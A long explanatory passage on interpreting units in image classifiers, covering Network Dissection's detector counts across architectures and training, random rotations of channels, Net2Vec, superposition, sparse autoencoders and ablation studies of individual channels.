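The remaining channels respond to materials. People chose these descriptions freely, so Broden's vocabulary did not produce the trend. Network Dissection's own labels show the same trend in VGG, GoogLeNet and ResNet-152. Part of the reason is that receptive fields grow with depth, and a first-layer filter 11 pixels wide is too small to cover a bed.

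### Which architecture has the most detectors?

Network Dissection found the most distinct concepts in the last convolutional layer of ResNet, followed by those of DenseNet, VGG, GoogLeNet and AlexNet. DenseNet is a later design in which each layer receives the outputs of all earlier layers in its block. Bau and colleagues conclude that deeper architectures appear to allow greater interpretability.

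But these layers differ in width as well as depth. ResNet-152 has 2,048 channels in its last convolutional layer, eight times as many as AlexNet, so it has more chances to match a concept. Zhou, Bau and colleagues acknowledge that the measure might favour large networks. When they divided the number of distinct concepts by the number of channels, VGG came first. That ratio favours small networks, because Broden has only 1,197 concepts. Even if ResNet-152 had a detector for every concept, its ratio would be 1,197/2,048, or 58%.

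ResNet came first even though its masks are coarser than AlexNet's and fit small objects less well. They are coarser because its last activation maps have 7 × 7 numbers, compared with 13 × 13 in AlexNet.

The choice of layer may also have put GoogLeNet at a disadvantage. Bau and colleagues' project page shows the two best detectors in each network for house, dog, train, plant and airplane. All ten of ResNet's are in its last block, but seven of GoogLeNet's ten are in an earlier one, inception_4e, which a comparison of last layers leaves out. One of the seven, named "airplane", also responds to white ellipsoids, so a network can be credited with a concept because of a channel that doesn't fit the name very well.

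In ResNet-152, the number of detectors for an object was barely correlated with their quality, measured by average IoU (correlation 0.08).

### Scenes, objects and the vocabulary

Networks trained on Places365 had channels that detected the largest number of distinct concepts, followed by those trained on Places205 and then ImageNet. Bau and colleagues give the same reason as the earlier study of scene networks, which is that detecting objects helps a network recognise scenes.

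Broden's vocabulary gives Places an advantage, though. It has 468 scene labels, and some of them, such as "airport terminal", are also categories the Places networks were trained to classify. Broden has only one label for all dogs, so the 15 dog channels the earlier study found in its ImageNet network would add just one concept to the score, even if each responded to a different breed.

Scene labels can't explain the whole gap, because only five of the 99 detectors in the Places AlexNet have scene names, and ResNet-152 has more distinct object detectors when trained on Places365 than on ImageNet. The problem with dog breeds remains, because it also affects the object count. A fair test would need labels as detailed for animals as Broden's are for rooms and streets.

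The training data may matter less in the middle of the network. MIT CSAIL lists 40 concepts in the third layer of an AlexNet trained on ImageNet and Places together, and 38 in the same layer of an AlexNet trained on Places205 alone.

### Networks trained without human labels

In self-supervised training, the correct answers come from the data itself. For example, a network might have to colour a grey photograph, put the shuffled pieces of a picture in order, or match a video frame to its sound. Bau and colleagues found that these networks had many texture detectors but few object detectors, and that none came close to the networks trained on ImageNet or Places.

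The counts for the fifth layer of four AlexNet-type networks, each with 256 channels, show the size of the gap:

| Training task | Detectors | Distinct concepts | Detectors named after objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scene labels (Places), MIT CSAIL | 99 | 61 | 51 |
| Matching frames to sounds, MIT CSAIL | 48 | 21 | 7 |
| Learning by moving, MIT CSAIL | 60 | 16 | 9 |
| Ego-motion, MIT CSAIL | 37 | 13 | 2 |

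The last two networks learned from how a view changes as the camera moves. Five of the nine object detectors in the "moving" network are for sky, as are both object detectors in the ego-motion network. An almost untrained network also has sky detectors, so these are little evidence of what the networks learned from their tasks. The sound network has detectors for cars and heads, which are more interesting because cars and people make sounds.

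The colouring network has almost no colour detectors because its input is grey. Bau and colleagues suggest that units represent whatever the network's task requires. The results fit this idea, but the idea came from those same results, and the networks also differ in their training images. Zhou, Bau and colleagues later trained an 18-layer ResNet from scratch to write captions for photographs, and many object detectors appeared, so human language can take the place of category labels.

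These experiments, from 2017 and 2018, do not show that training without labels must produce few object detectors, because the self-supervised networks of that time were also much worse at recognising things than networks trained with labels.

### When detectors appear during training

Bau and colleagues dissected an AlexNet at many points as it trained on Places205. Detectors for objects and parts began to appear at about 10,000 iterations. Each iteration uses 256 photographs, so they appeared after about 2.56 million photographs, or roughly one pass through the training set.

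The number of detectors in the fifth layer hardly changed after that, but their variety grew. MIT CSAIL lists 88 detectors for 29 concepts after 12,164 iterations, and at least 19 of these detectors are for grass or sky. After 1,200,818 iterations, there were 102 detectors for 64 concepts. After twice as many iterations, there were 99 detectors for 61 concepts, so the variety had stopped growing.

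Bau and colleagues found no evidence that channels moved from one category to another, for example from texture to object. Their project page describes channels that change from simple concepts such as "road" to more complex ones such as "car", which is consistent with that finding only because Broden counts roads as objects. Zhou, Bau and colleagues followed two such channels, which first detected roads and later became detectors for cars and airplanes. A count by category does not show this large change in what the channels respond to.

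### Random starts, dropout and batch normalisation

To test how much random initialisation affects the results, Bau and colleagues trained the same AlexNet three more times from different random weights. All the runs had accuracy close to 50.0% and similar numbers of detectors and distinct concepts. This shows that the totals are stable, but not that the runs produce the same detectors.

They then changed one training technique at a time:

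- Dropout switches off randomly chosen units at each training step. Without it, the network had more texture detectors and fewer object detectors, and its accuracy was 49.2%.
- Batch normalisation rescales each channel's activations using their average and spread over the current batch of images. With it, the number of detectors fell considerably, although accuracy was 50.5%.

Measuring accuracy therefore would not have shown that the channels had become harder to name. Bau and colleagues suspect that batch normalisation lets the network spread a concept over several channels more easily.

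The project index lists only one run without dropout and one with batch normalisation. The repeated baseline runs were so similar that the large drop with batch normalisation is unlikely to be chance, but a smaller difference could easily be noise. The drop may also be specific to AlexNet, since ResNet and DenseNet both use batch normalisation throughout and have the largest number of distinct concepts.

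### Does a wider layer detect more?

Bau and colleagues also tripled the fifth layer of AlexNet from 256 to 768 channels. They removed the fully connected layers and connected the average of each channel's map directly to the class outputs. The new network was 0.5% less accurate on Places365 but had many more detectors and distinct concepts. Zhou, Bau and colleagues then tripled the earlier layers as well, except the first, and again found more distinct concepts, with accuracy about 0.5% higher.

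Widening the fifth layer further, to 1,024 or 2,048 channels, added few distinct concepts. If extra channels picked up new concepts only by chance, the increase should have continued. Bau and colleagues suggest that AlexNet may be unable to separate more concepts, or that more concepts may not help it recognise scenes. A third possibility is that the additional channels respond to things Broden does not label.

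The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of width, because it also removed the fully connected layers. It does suggest that a better test of architecture would compare ResNet-152 with an AlexNet that has 2,048 channels in its last convolutional layer.

### Detectors and accuracy on a new task

Bau and colleagues tested whether networks with more detectors also have more useful features. They trained a linear classifier on the activations of each network's last convolutional layer to recognise human actions in the action40 data set. The classifier tended to be more accurate when the network had more distinct object detectors.

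One notable exception was ResNet-152 trained on ImageNet, which had the best accuracy of all despite having fewer distinct object detectors than ResNet-152 trained on Places365. Bau and colleagues suggest that the concepts also have to suit the new task. The longer study supports this with three more data sets. Features from Places networks did better on two sets of scenes, and features from ImageNet networks did better on a set of objects.

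The correlation between the number of detectors and accuracy is weaker evidence than it looks, because the networks form two clusters. Supervised networks are high on both measures and self-supervised networks are low on both, which would produce a positive correlation even if the two measures were unrelated within each cluster. Supervised training on a large labelled data set could improve both without one causing the other.

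### Retraining a network on new labels

Engineers often fine-tune a trained network, which means they continue training it on a new task. Zhou, Bau and colleagues took an AlexNet trained on ImageNet and fine-tuned it on Places365, and did the reverse with another AlexNet. The fine-tuned networks were almost as accurate as networks trained from scratch, and they trained faster.

In the fifth layer, 139 of 256 channels kept their concept when the network moved from ImageNet to Places, and 135 did in the other direction. Both counts are higher than the number of detectors in a typical AlexNet, so they probably include many channels whose labels fall below the IoU cut-off. Such labels change easily, so some of the apparent changes may be noise.

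Of the 117 channels that changed during fine-tuning on Places, 47 switched to concepts with similar shapes, 31 to similar textures, 18 to similar colours and 13 to similar objects. The other eight showed no clear similarity. One channel that had detected white dogs became a waterfall detector, after being labelled "white" and "crystalline" in between. Others changed from dogs to horses and cows, which appear in Places categories such as pasture. Fine-tuning therefore seems to reuse what a channel already responds to, even when its old and new labels are unrelated.

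### How precise are the scores?

Every comparison depends on which channels pass the cut-off of 0.04, and each IoU is an estimate from a limited set of photographs. Yan, Oikarinen and Weng (2025), in *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability*, derived how far such an estimate can be from the value one would get with unlimited images. They treat each image as a simple yes or no for both the channel and the concept. With a probability of at least 1 − δ, the error of the IoU is no larger than

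$$r = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2n}}$$

where *n* is the number of images in which the channel is active, the concept is present, or both. For δ = 0.05 and *n* = 100, the bound is about 0.14, more than three times the cut-off. For *n* = 10,000, it is about 0.014. The usual error is smaller than this guarantee, and Network Dissection counts pixels instead of whole images, so the figures are only a rough guide. Still, Broden has 38 images per scene on average, and a scene detector near the cut-off could easily pass with one sample of photographs and fail with another. All networks face the same photographs, so some of this error cancels out when one compares them, but this does not help with judging a single channel.

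### Vision transformers and other later networks

*CLIP-Dissect* (2022) replaces the hand-labelled photographs with CLIP, which can score how well any word fits any image. It labels each unit with the word whose scores over a set of images best match the unit's activations, so it works on any type of network. In a vision transformer trained on ImageNet, the most interpretable neurons responded to places such as kitchens and highways, although all the training labels named objects. This reverses the early result, in which scene labels produced object detectors. But it describes only the most interpretable neurons, so it doesn't show what a typical neuron responds to.

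Researchers have done far less of this work on transformers. *From Colors to Classes* (2025) found very little earlier research on which concepts appear in which layers. It cites one study in which the early and middle layers encoded fewer concepts than the last layer, and those concepts poorly matched the categories of WordNet, a large dictionary of related words.

Human ratings suggest that concepts become more complex in the deeper layers of vision transformers, as they do in convolutional networks. For *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025), people annotated 200 features in each layer of three transformers, about 6,600 in all. These features came from sparse autoencoders and were not the networks' own neurons. In a blind comparison, raters judged the features significantly more interpretable than the neurons in every layer.

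Network Dissection ranked newer and deeper networks higher in 2017, but that ranking has not held up as a general rule about individual units. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel tested how well people understand single units and found no such advantage. The two results are compatible because Network Dissection counted the distinct concepts in a layer, while the test with people measured how predictable each unit is. A wide layer can cover many concepts even if its average channel is no easier to understand.

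Researchers still use Broden and the 0.04 cut-off, though often for directions (weighted combinations of channels) instead of single channels. *Learning Encoding-Decoding Direction Pairs to Unveil Concepts of Influence* (2025) reports 407 detectors for 269 concepts among 512 learned directions in ResNet-18. Of these concepts, 165 are scenes and 66 are objects. Scene labels apply to whole photographs and are easier to match than outlined objects, so the total of 269 is hard to compare with AlexNet's 61, most of which are not scenes.

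## Is the single channel the right thing to study?

At each position in an image, a layer with 256 channels produces 256 numbers, which are the coordinates of a point in a space with one axis per channel. Someone studying a single channel is looking at one coordinate. But any weighted combination of the channels, called a direction, also gives one number per position, so it has its own activation map and top images. If three channels give 5, 2 and 10, the direction with weights 0.6, 0 and 0.8 gives 3 + 0 + 8 = 11. A channel is the direction with a weight of 1 on itself and 0 on every other channel. A layer has infinitely many directions, so anyone who studies only the 256 channels assumes that they are special.

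### Random directions look meaningful too

Szegedy and colleagues, in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, tested this assumption in 2013. They looked for the held-out images with the highest values of

$$\langle \phi(x), e_i \rangle \qquad \text{and} \qquad \langle \phi(x), v \rangle$$

Here φ(*x*) is the list of a layer's outputs for the image *x*, and the angle brackets mean "multiply matching entries and add the products". The vector *e<sub>i</sub>* picks out unit *i*, and *v* is a random direction.

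One of their networks was trained to recognise handwritten digits from the MNIST data set. The top images of one unit were 0s, 5s and 6s, which all have a round stroke at the bottom. The top images of one random direction were 2s and 3s, which have a round stroke at the upper right. They repeated the comparison with AlexNet and ImageNet photographs, and again the top images seemed to belong together for both single units and random directions. They concluded that single units are no better than random directions for inspecting a layer, and that the meaning lies in the whole space of activations.

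This evidence is thin. They judged a few example rows by eye and gave no scores. A trained network also tends to give similar activations to similar images, so the images that score highest in any direction may well resemble each other. With digits, a person can find a shared stroke in almost any row that contains only 2s and 3s.

### Rotating the channels

Bau and colleagues turned the question into one that Network Dissection could answer with a count. They took the 256 channels in the fifth layer of an AlexNet trained on Places205 and replaced them with 256 new ones, each a weighted combination of all the old ones:

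$$r = Q f(x), \qquad Q^{T}Q = I$$

*f*(*x*) is the layer's original output, *Q* is a 256 × 256 table of weights that rotates the space, and *I* is the table that leaves everything unchanged. The condition on the right means that multiplying by the flipped table *Q<sup>T</sup>* undoes the rotation exactly.

Suppose a layer has only a lamp channel and a grass channel, and *Q* rotates them by 45 degrees. The new channels are then (lamp − grass)/√2 and (lamp + grass)/√2. A lamp that gave (8, 0) now gives (5.7, 5.7), and grass that gave (0, 8) gives (−5.7, 5.7). The second new channel responds equally to lamps and grass, so neither name fits it well. But no information is lost, because the sum of the new channels divided by √2 is the old lamp channel. If the rest of the network, *g*, first undoes the rotation, it makes exactly the same predictions as before:

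$$g'(r) = g(Q^{T} r)$$

The rotation therefore changes only which directions count as channels. If meaningful directions are common throughout the space, the rotated layer should have about as many concept detectors as the original, though for different concepts. If training lines concepts up with channels, it should have fewer.

Bau and colleagues drew *Q* at random, with every rotation equally likely, and the number of distinct concepts with a detector fell by 80%. If the original layer had detectors for the 61 concepts on MIT CSAIL's results page, about 12 would remain. That is close to the ten concepts in one layer of the almost untrained AlexNet, so some of the remaining detectors may mean little.

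Bau et al. (2017) also rotated the layer only part of the way, using fractional powers of *Q*. In the example with lamps and grass, *Q*<sup>0.5</sup> is a rotation of 22.5 degrees. The number of concepts fell gradually as the rotation grew, so directions close to a channel keep some of its meaning.

### Why the two studies disagree

The two tests probably used different layers. Szegedy and colleagues focused mainly on the last layer of features before the class outputs, whereas the rotation test used a convolutional layer, and neither team ran its test on the other's layer.

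The criteria differed more. A random direction in a layer with 256 channels has a positive weight on about half of them, so many different things can excite it. Its ten top images may still all show the same thing if one of those channels happens to respond very strongly to a few photographs. Network Dissection uses about 53,000 responses instead of ten images, which makes a mixture much harder to miss. Because a program does the labelling, nobody can read a common theme into the images after seeing them. But the program can detect only the concepts in its vocabulary, so a random direction that consistently responded to something unlabelled would have counted as a failure.

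In *Feature Visualization*, Olah and colleagues reported that their experience was broadly consistent with both results, since random directions often seemed interpretable to them too. The two results are compatible if random directions often have top images that look alike but seldom match a concept as well as a channel does.

There is also reason to expect channels to be special because the ReLU acts on each one separately, as Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) point out in *Toy Models of Superposition*. Suppose two channels have values 3 and −1, which the ReLU turns into 3 and 0. If we rotate them by 45 degrees first, they become 2.8 and 1.4, the ReLU leaves both unchanged, and rotating back gives 3 and −1 again. The ReLU therefore treats the channels differently from other directions, and training can take advantage of this by giving a feature its own channel. Without a nonlinear step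 like this, one could rotate a layer and adjust the next layer's weights to match without changing what the network computes, so there would be no reason to expect individual units to mean anything. Elhage and colleagues add that a ReLU makes it possible for features to line up with channels but does not guarantee it.

### Better than random is a low bar

The rotation test shows that channels are better than random directions, at least in this layer, but not that they are the best directions. In a space with 256 dimensions, a direction can be much better than random and still be far from the best. The cosine of the angle between two directions is 1 if they are the same and 0 if they are at right angles. Between a fixed direction and a random one, its size is typically about 1/√256, or 0.06. Suppose the network represents lamps along a direction whose cosine with the nearest channel is only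 0.5, an angle of 60 degrees. That cosine is still about eight times the typical value for a random direction, so the channel would easily beat random directions while missing much of what the network represents about lamps.

The partial rotations do not close this gap. A rotation in 256 dimensions has 32,640 independent angles, and a random *Q* changes nearly all of them arbitrarily. Finding fewer detectors along such a path is weak evidence about whether a carefully chosen rotation would yield more. Settling that requires searching for good directions.

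### Combining channels to match a concept

Fong and Vedaldi (2018) did such a search with Net2Vec. Unlike Network Dissection, Net2Vec starts from the concept instead of the channel. It learns one weight for each channel, so that the weighted sum of the activation maps picks out the concept:

$$M_c(x) = \sum_k w_{c,k}\, A_k(x)$$

Suppose one channel gives 6 for lampshades and 6 for plates, and another gives 6 for lampshades and 6 for traffic lights. Neither channel alone separates lampshades from the other object it responds to. Their sum is 12 for lampshades and 6 for each of the others, so a threshold of 9 separates the lampshades.

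Fong and Vedaldi found that most concepts, like this one, need several channels, and that a channel often helps to encode several concepts. Weighted combinations of channels also gave a better description of what a layer represents than single channels did. *Local Concept Embeddings for Analysis of Concept Distributions in Vision DNN Feature Spaces* (2023) compares its own method with Network Dissection and Net2Vec, and describes Network Dissection's use of one channel per concept as naive. It also includes a version of Net2Vec with 16 non-zero weights, the number Fong and Vedaldi recommended for objects. A concept in a layer with hundreds of channels may therefore need more than one of them but only a small share.

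The comparison between one channel and many is slightly unfair to the single channel. A single channel is a combination with one non-zero weight, so the best combination always does at least as well as the best channel on the photographs used to choose the weights. Only new photographs can show a real advantage. But Agrawal and colleagues had reached a similar conclusion by a different route, when they counted the channels needed to recognise a class.

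Net2Vec also needs someone to choose a concept to look for. It can show that a layer contains enough information to find lamps, but not which directions a person would find in the layer if they weren't already looking for lamps.

### Dog noses and metal poles

If several concepts share a channel, its top images may show unrelated things. In *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens*, Black, Sharkey et al. (2022) give the example of unit 233 in a late layer of GoogLeNet, which responds to dog noses, metal poles and perhaps boats. Researchers call such a unit polysemantic, and usually find one by noticing that its top images fall into separate groups. Black et al. say that Nguyen et al. (2016) and Olah et al. (2017) were perhaps the first to identify such units explicitly in image classifiers.

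A unit can have varied top images without being polysemantic. Nguyen and colleagues made eight kinds of image for the "grocery store" output, and all of them show grocery stores. No single term like that covers both dog noses and metal poles.

Black and colleagues used a PyTorch version of GoogLeNet that, unlike the original, has batch normalisation. Bau and colleagues found far fewer concept detectors in an AlexNet with batch normalisation than in one without it, so the PyTorch version may have more polysemantic units than the original GoogLeNet. This is a guess, because none of these researchers compared the two versions.

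Polysemantic units are a practical problem as well as a theoretical one. *Neuron-based explanations of neural networks sacrifice completeness and interpretability* (2020) argues that single-neuron explanations leave out whatever the network spreads over several neurons, and that people can look at only a limited number of pictures.

*Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* (2019) studies combinations of units that occur in the network's own activity. It compares units to letters of the alphabet, which reveal much less about English than common words do. The method feeds a million ImageNet photographs through GoogLeNet and records the activations of all the units in a layer at one random position in each. It arranges these lists of activations on a flat map so that similar ones lie close together, divides the map into a grid, averages the activations in each cell and synthesises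 an image for each average.

In a middle layer, the map for the class "fireboat" contains separate regions for windows, cranes and water. The window region supports "streetcar" even more strongly than "fireboat", so the class depends on the combination. A list of single units would not easily show this. But the atlas shows only combinations that are common in the chosen photographs, and it averages them before making a picture, so it cannot show whether "windows" is one direction or several.

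### Three features in two units

Elhage and colleagues offer an explanation, which they call superposition, for why a network would put unrelated features in one unit. A feature here is a property of the input, such as the presence of a dog's nose. A layer can represent more features than it has units if it gives each feature its own direction and lets the directions overlap slightly.

They demonstrated this with very small networks trained on artificial data. Each input *x* is a list of features, most of which are zero. The network compresses the list into fewer numbers and then tries to recover it:

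$$h = Wx, \qquad x' = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^{T}h + b)$$

Each column of *W* is the direction for one feature, *b* is a list of constants, and training reduces the squared difference between *x* and *x′*. For three equally important and equally rare features in two units, the best directions point to the corners of an equilateral triangle. For example, a dog, a lamp and a boat could have the directions (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87), with *b* = 0.

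If only the dog is present, the two units hold (1, 0). To recover the features, the network multiplies this by each direction and adds up, which gives 1 for the dog and −0.5 for each of the others. The ReLU turns the negative values into zero, so the answer is exactly right. The table shows what happens for other inputs:

| Present | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Recovered dog | Recovered lamp | Recovered boat |
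|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Lamp | −0.5 | 0.87 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Boat | −0.5 | −0.87 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Dog and lamp | 0.5 | 0.87 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| All three | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The two units can represent three features without error as long as only one is present at a time. With two present, the network recovers each at half strength, and with all three it recovers nothing. If each feature occurs independently in 5% of images, about 95% of the images that contain a feature contain only one, so errors are rare. If each occurs in 50% of images, half of all images contain at least two, and it would be better to represent two features properly and ignore the third.

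Studying the units one at a time would be misleading. The top images of unit 1 show dogs and those of unit 2 show lamps, so each unit seems to respond to a single feature, but no unit has boats among its top images. If we rotate the triangle by half a turn, the network recovers the features exactly as before. But unit 1 now gives 0.5 for both lamps and boats, so it is polysemantic, and no unit responds only to dogs any more.

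Rotations make no difference here because the two units have no ReLU of their own. Elhage and colleagues therefore also trained networks with a ReLU on the hidden units. Many of these units represented a single feature, but as the features became rarer, more units became polysemantic, and some networks had both kinds of unit. Such a mix would explain why channels did better than random directions in the rotation test, while Net2Vec still does better with several channels than with one.

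Superposition also suggests that things which rarely occur together are more likely to share a unit. In the small networks, features that never occur together tended to overlap, since they cannot interfere with each other. One could test this on a real network by checking whether the things that excite a polysemantic unit appear together in photographs less often than chance.

Elhage and colleagues found that when superposition formed in their small networks, the networks became more than three times as vulnerable to adversarial changes, because a small change to one feature's input also affects the others. If the same happens in large networks, it would link the two main findings of Szegedy and colleagues, adversarial examples and meaningful random directions. It would also fit the result that synthesised images help people more with a ResNet-50 trained to resist such changes. Elhage and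 colleagues are cautious about this and about the whole theory, writing that it is very unclear what carries over from small networks to real ones.

### Looking for directions without labels

If a layer represents its features in superposition, one can try to recover them from its activations. A sparse autoencoder is a small extra network that does this without labels. Its encoder turns the activations *e* at one position into a longer list of numbers *z*, and its decoder rebuilds the activations from them:

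$$z = \sigma\big(W_{enc}(e - b_{pre}) + b_{enc}\big), \qquad \hat{e} = b_{pre} + \sum_k z_k d_k$$

Here σ is a nonlinear function such as a ReLU, the *b* terms are constants, and each *d<sub>k</sub>* is a direction in the layer. Training makes *ê* close to *e* while keeping most of the numbers in *z* at or near zero. Researchers then study each *z<sub>k</sub>* as if it were a unit, with its own top images.

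The method assumes that the sparsest description is the most meaningful, and the triangle shows how this can fail. When a dog and a lamp appear together, the two units have activations (0.5, 0.87). An autoencoder with the three original directions needs two active features to describe this, but with a fourth direction, (0.5, 0.87), it needs only one. If dogs and lamps often appear together, training may therefore produce a "dog with lamp" feature, even though the network represents them separately.

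There is some good evidence that autoencoder features are easier to understand than units, including the blind comparison on vision transformers described in the previous section. Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, are more doubtful. They trained three types of autoencoder on the activations of three vision networks (DINOv2, ViT and SigLIP) with three sets of photographs, which makes 27 combinations. They then tested whether a description of a feature predicts when it is active:

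1. Divide each image into a 4 × 4 grid and have an image-captioning model describe each square.
2. Give a language model the captions and the feature's activations for five of its top images, and ask what the feature responds to.
3. Give a language model that explanation and the captions for five other top images and five random ones, and ask it to predict the activation in every square.
4. Compute the correlation between the predicted and actual activations. This is the autointerpretability score, which is 1 for perfect predictions and about 0 for useless ones.

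The table gives averages over the nine combinations for each type of autoencoder. Reconstruction is 1 if the autoencoder rebuilds the activations perfectly. The monosemanticity score, from earlier work by Pach and colleagues, is higher when the images that activate a feature are more alike.

| Autoencoder | Features active | Reconstruction | Monosemanticity score | Autointerpretability score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
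| Standard | 50% | 0.96 | 0.040 | 0.26 |
| TopK | 20% | 0.94 | 0.022 | 0.08 |
| Matching pursuit | 0.8% | 0.95 | 0.006 | 0.35 |

All three rebuild the activations almost equally well, so reconstruction quality doesn't show which features a person could understand. The two scores meant to measure this rank them differently. The standard autoencoder scores best on monosemanticity, while matching pursuit scores worst on monosemanticity and best on autointerpretability. Chiaburu and colleagues conclude that no single measure of this kind is enough to verify that the features are interpretable.

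Their low scores are not strong evidence against the features. Captions leave out visual details, and many of the resulting explanations used generic words, so a clear feature could score low because the captioning model missed its pattern. The standard autoencoder is also hardly sparse if half of its features are active at once. The main comparison covers only autoencoder features, so we can't tell from it whether the networks' own units would have done better or worse.

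The autointerpretability score measures something, since it fell from 0.35 to about zero when Chiaburu and colleagues shuffled the captions. Their check against human judgement is weaker, because the sixteen people who took part explained and predicted only two features, "branches" and "water". The language model's scores for individual images correlated with the people's at 0.62, but with only 14 images the true value could plausibly lie between 0.13 and 0.87.

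Chiaburu and colleagues also cite several studies from 2025 and 2026 that found autoencoder features unstable or fragile. Some researchers have responded by going back to labelled photographs. Klotz and colleagues (2026), for example, compare the features with concepts that people annotated in pictures of birds and everyday scenes. This essentially applies Network Dissection's approach to learned directions, and it also depends on a vocabulary of labelled concepts.

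### Are directions enough?

Even a perfect autoencoder would describe a layer only in terms of directions, which Black and colleagues argue have their own problem. If a direction stands for a concept, making the activations stronger should strengthen the concept without turning it into a different one. When they scaled up one layer's activations for a photograph of a cougar, the network's answer changed to "cheetah".

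Because of the ReLU, strengthening a response can change the direction of the next layer's output. Suppose two units in that layer compute ReLU(*h* − 1) and ReLU(*h* − 3) from the same response *h*. They give (1, 0) for *h* = 2 and (3, 1) for *h* = 4. The direction changes because the second unit has switched on.

Black and colleagues therefore propose describing a network by regions of its activation space, which they call polytopes. Within one region, no later ReLU switches on or off, so the network behaves like a weighted sum and a direction keeps its meaning. They report that polytopes can identify parts of the space with a single meaning even when a direction has several. But the number of polytopes grows exponentially with the number of units, and they are much harder to reason about than directions. Black and colleagues accept that polytopes are worth this difficulty only if they predict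 a network's behaviour better than directions do.

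## Does the network use a channel for what its label says?

A channel labelled "lamp" is active where photographs show lamps, but the network may not use it. If every weight that later layers attach to this channel were zero, the channel would have no effect on any prediction, yet its activation maps, top images and IoU would stay the same. Names and pictures can't rule this out because they depend only on what the network computes up to the channel.

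To find out whether the network uses a channel for what its label says, researchers have to intervene. In an ablation, they set the channel's output to zero for every photograph, leave the rest of the network unchanged, and measure how much worse it performs. This shows which channels matter, much as Zeiler and Fergus had covered parts of a photograph to see which regions matter.

### Selective units and average damage

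Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, ablated units one at a time in three networks: a small fully connected network for handwritten digits, an 11-layer convolutional network for CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten classes), and a 50-layer ResNet for ImageNet. They also measured each unit's class selectivity with the CCMAS formula that Gale and colleagues later criticised, applied to the class that excites the unit most. The score is 0 for a unit that responds equally to every class and 1 for a unit that responds to only one.

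Removing selective units did little or no more damage than removing others, which suggests that the networks did not rely mainly on them. The correlation between selectivity and damage was only 0.095 in the digit network and −0.428 in the CIFAR-10 network, where removing selective channels tended to do less damage. Early layers accounted for most of this negative correlation, and later layers showed no relationship. Selective channels also mattered no more than others in the ImageNet network. Morcos and colleagues warned that studying highly selective units, or synthesising images for single units, may be misleading.

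They also noted that they had measured selectivity for classes, not for features such as lamps, and the two can differ greatly. Suppose a channel detects lamps perfectly, and its average response is 10 in 100 of the 365 Places categories and 0 in the rest. For any one of those 100 categories, the other 364 average 990/364 = 2.7, so the channel gets a middling class selectivity of (10 − 2.7)/(10 + 2.7) = 0.57.

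### Counting the damage class by class

In *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018) repeated the experiment with AlexNet and an 18-layer ResNet, and also recorded how much accuracy fell for each class. In an AlexNet trained on Places, one channel responds to beds. Removing it lowered overall accuracy only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but lowered accuracy by 23 percentage points for "youth hostel" and by 15 for "bedroom". Removing a channel that responds to waterfalls lowered accuracy for the "waterfall" class by 50 points.

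Every class has the same number of test photographs, so the overall drop in accuracy is the average of the drops for each class. If removing channel A lowers accuracy by 50 points on one class and leaves the other 364 unchanged, the overall drop is 50/365 = 0.14 points. If removing channel B lowers accuracy by half a point on every class, the overall drop is 0.5 points. Measured by overall accuracy, B is more than three times as important as A, although only A is essential to any class.

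In the Places AlexNet, removing more selective channels did less damage to overall accuracy, as Morcos and colleagues had found, but more damage to the class that suffered most. Both results can be true because a large loss in one class barely changes an average over many classes. This explanation works less well for CIFAR-10, where a 50-point loss in one of ten classes would lower the average by 5 points, which would be hard to miss. It fits ImageNet better, where the same loss in one of 1,000 classes would lower the average by only 0.05 points.

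For over half of the channels in AlexNet's fifth layer, removing that channel alone lowered accuracy on at least one class by more than 10 points. These figures are somewhat inflated, because each is the largest loss among 365 classes, and with 200 test photographs per class, a few classes will lose accuracy by chance. Zhou and colleagues therefore also removed random directions, using the same kind of rotation that tested whether channels are special. The largest class losses were smaller for random directions than for channels, so chance does not explain the whole effect.

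In a more direct test of the labels, they trained a simple classifier to predict which scene category's accuracy would fall most if a channel were removed, given the channel's IoU with each of about 1,200 Broden concepts. They trained it on channels from three AlexNets and tested it on channels from two others with different starting weights. It was right for 38.7% of the channels, whereas a random guess among 365 categories would be right about 0.3% of the time. Class selectivity predicted the category about equally well (38.1%). What a channel detects therefore helps predict what the network uses it for, although the prediction was wrong for most channels.

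Applying dropout to half of the fifth layer's channels during training greatly reduced the largest losses in class accuracy from removing a channel. Network Dissection could also name far fewer of the channels. Overall accuracy was 2% lower. Individual channels in the fourth layer became more important to particular classes, apparently to make up for the change.

### Twenty channels for a ski resort

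Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, asked how few channels a class depends on. They studied the 512 channels in the last convolutional layer of a VGG-16 trained on Places365. Using the training photographs, they ranked the channels for each scene class by how much removing each one alone reduced the network's accuracy on that class. They then used different photographs to measure the effect of removing channels, so that a lucky choice of channels could not inflate the result.

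They measured how accurately the network told one class from all the others, weighting the score so that guessing gives 50%. For "ski resort", the four most important channels were detectors for snow, mountains, houses and trees.

| Channels removed | Accuracy for "ski resort" | Accuracy over all 365 classes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| The 4 most important | 64.0% | not given |
| The 20 most important | 53.5% | 52.6% |
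| The other 492 | 77.7% | 2.1% |

Twenty channels were therefore nearly enough for the network to recognise this class, and without them it could hardly do so. On average across the 365 classes, removing each class's 20 most important channels left an accuracy of 53.0%, while removing the other 492 reduced accuracy by only 3.6%.

The network uses the 20 channels for other classes besides ski resorts. Overall accuracy fell by 0.7 points, and getting every ski resort image wrong would account for at most 100/365 = 0.27 points of that. This makes sense for a snow detector. Bau and colleagues also found that channels among the four most important for many classes tended to have higher IoUs than channels in the top four for one class or none.

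When an adversarial change to a photograph of a ski resort made the network classify it as a bedroom, the responses of the snow, mountain, house and tree channels fell, and those of the bed, head and sofa channels rose. Across 1,000 adversarial images, the channels whose responses changed most were the ones ablation had identified as important to the true class or the false one.

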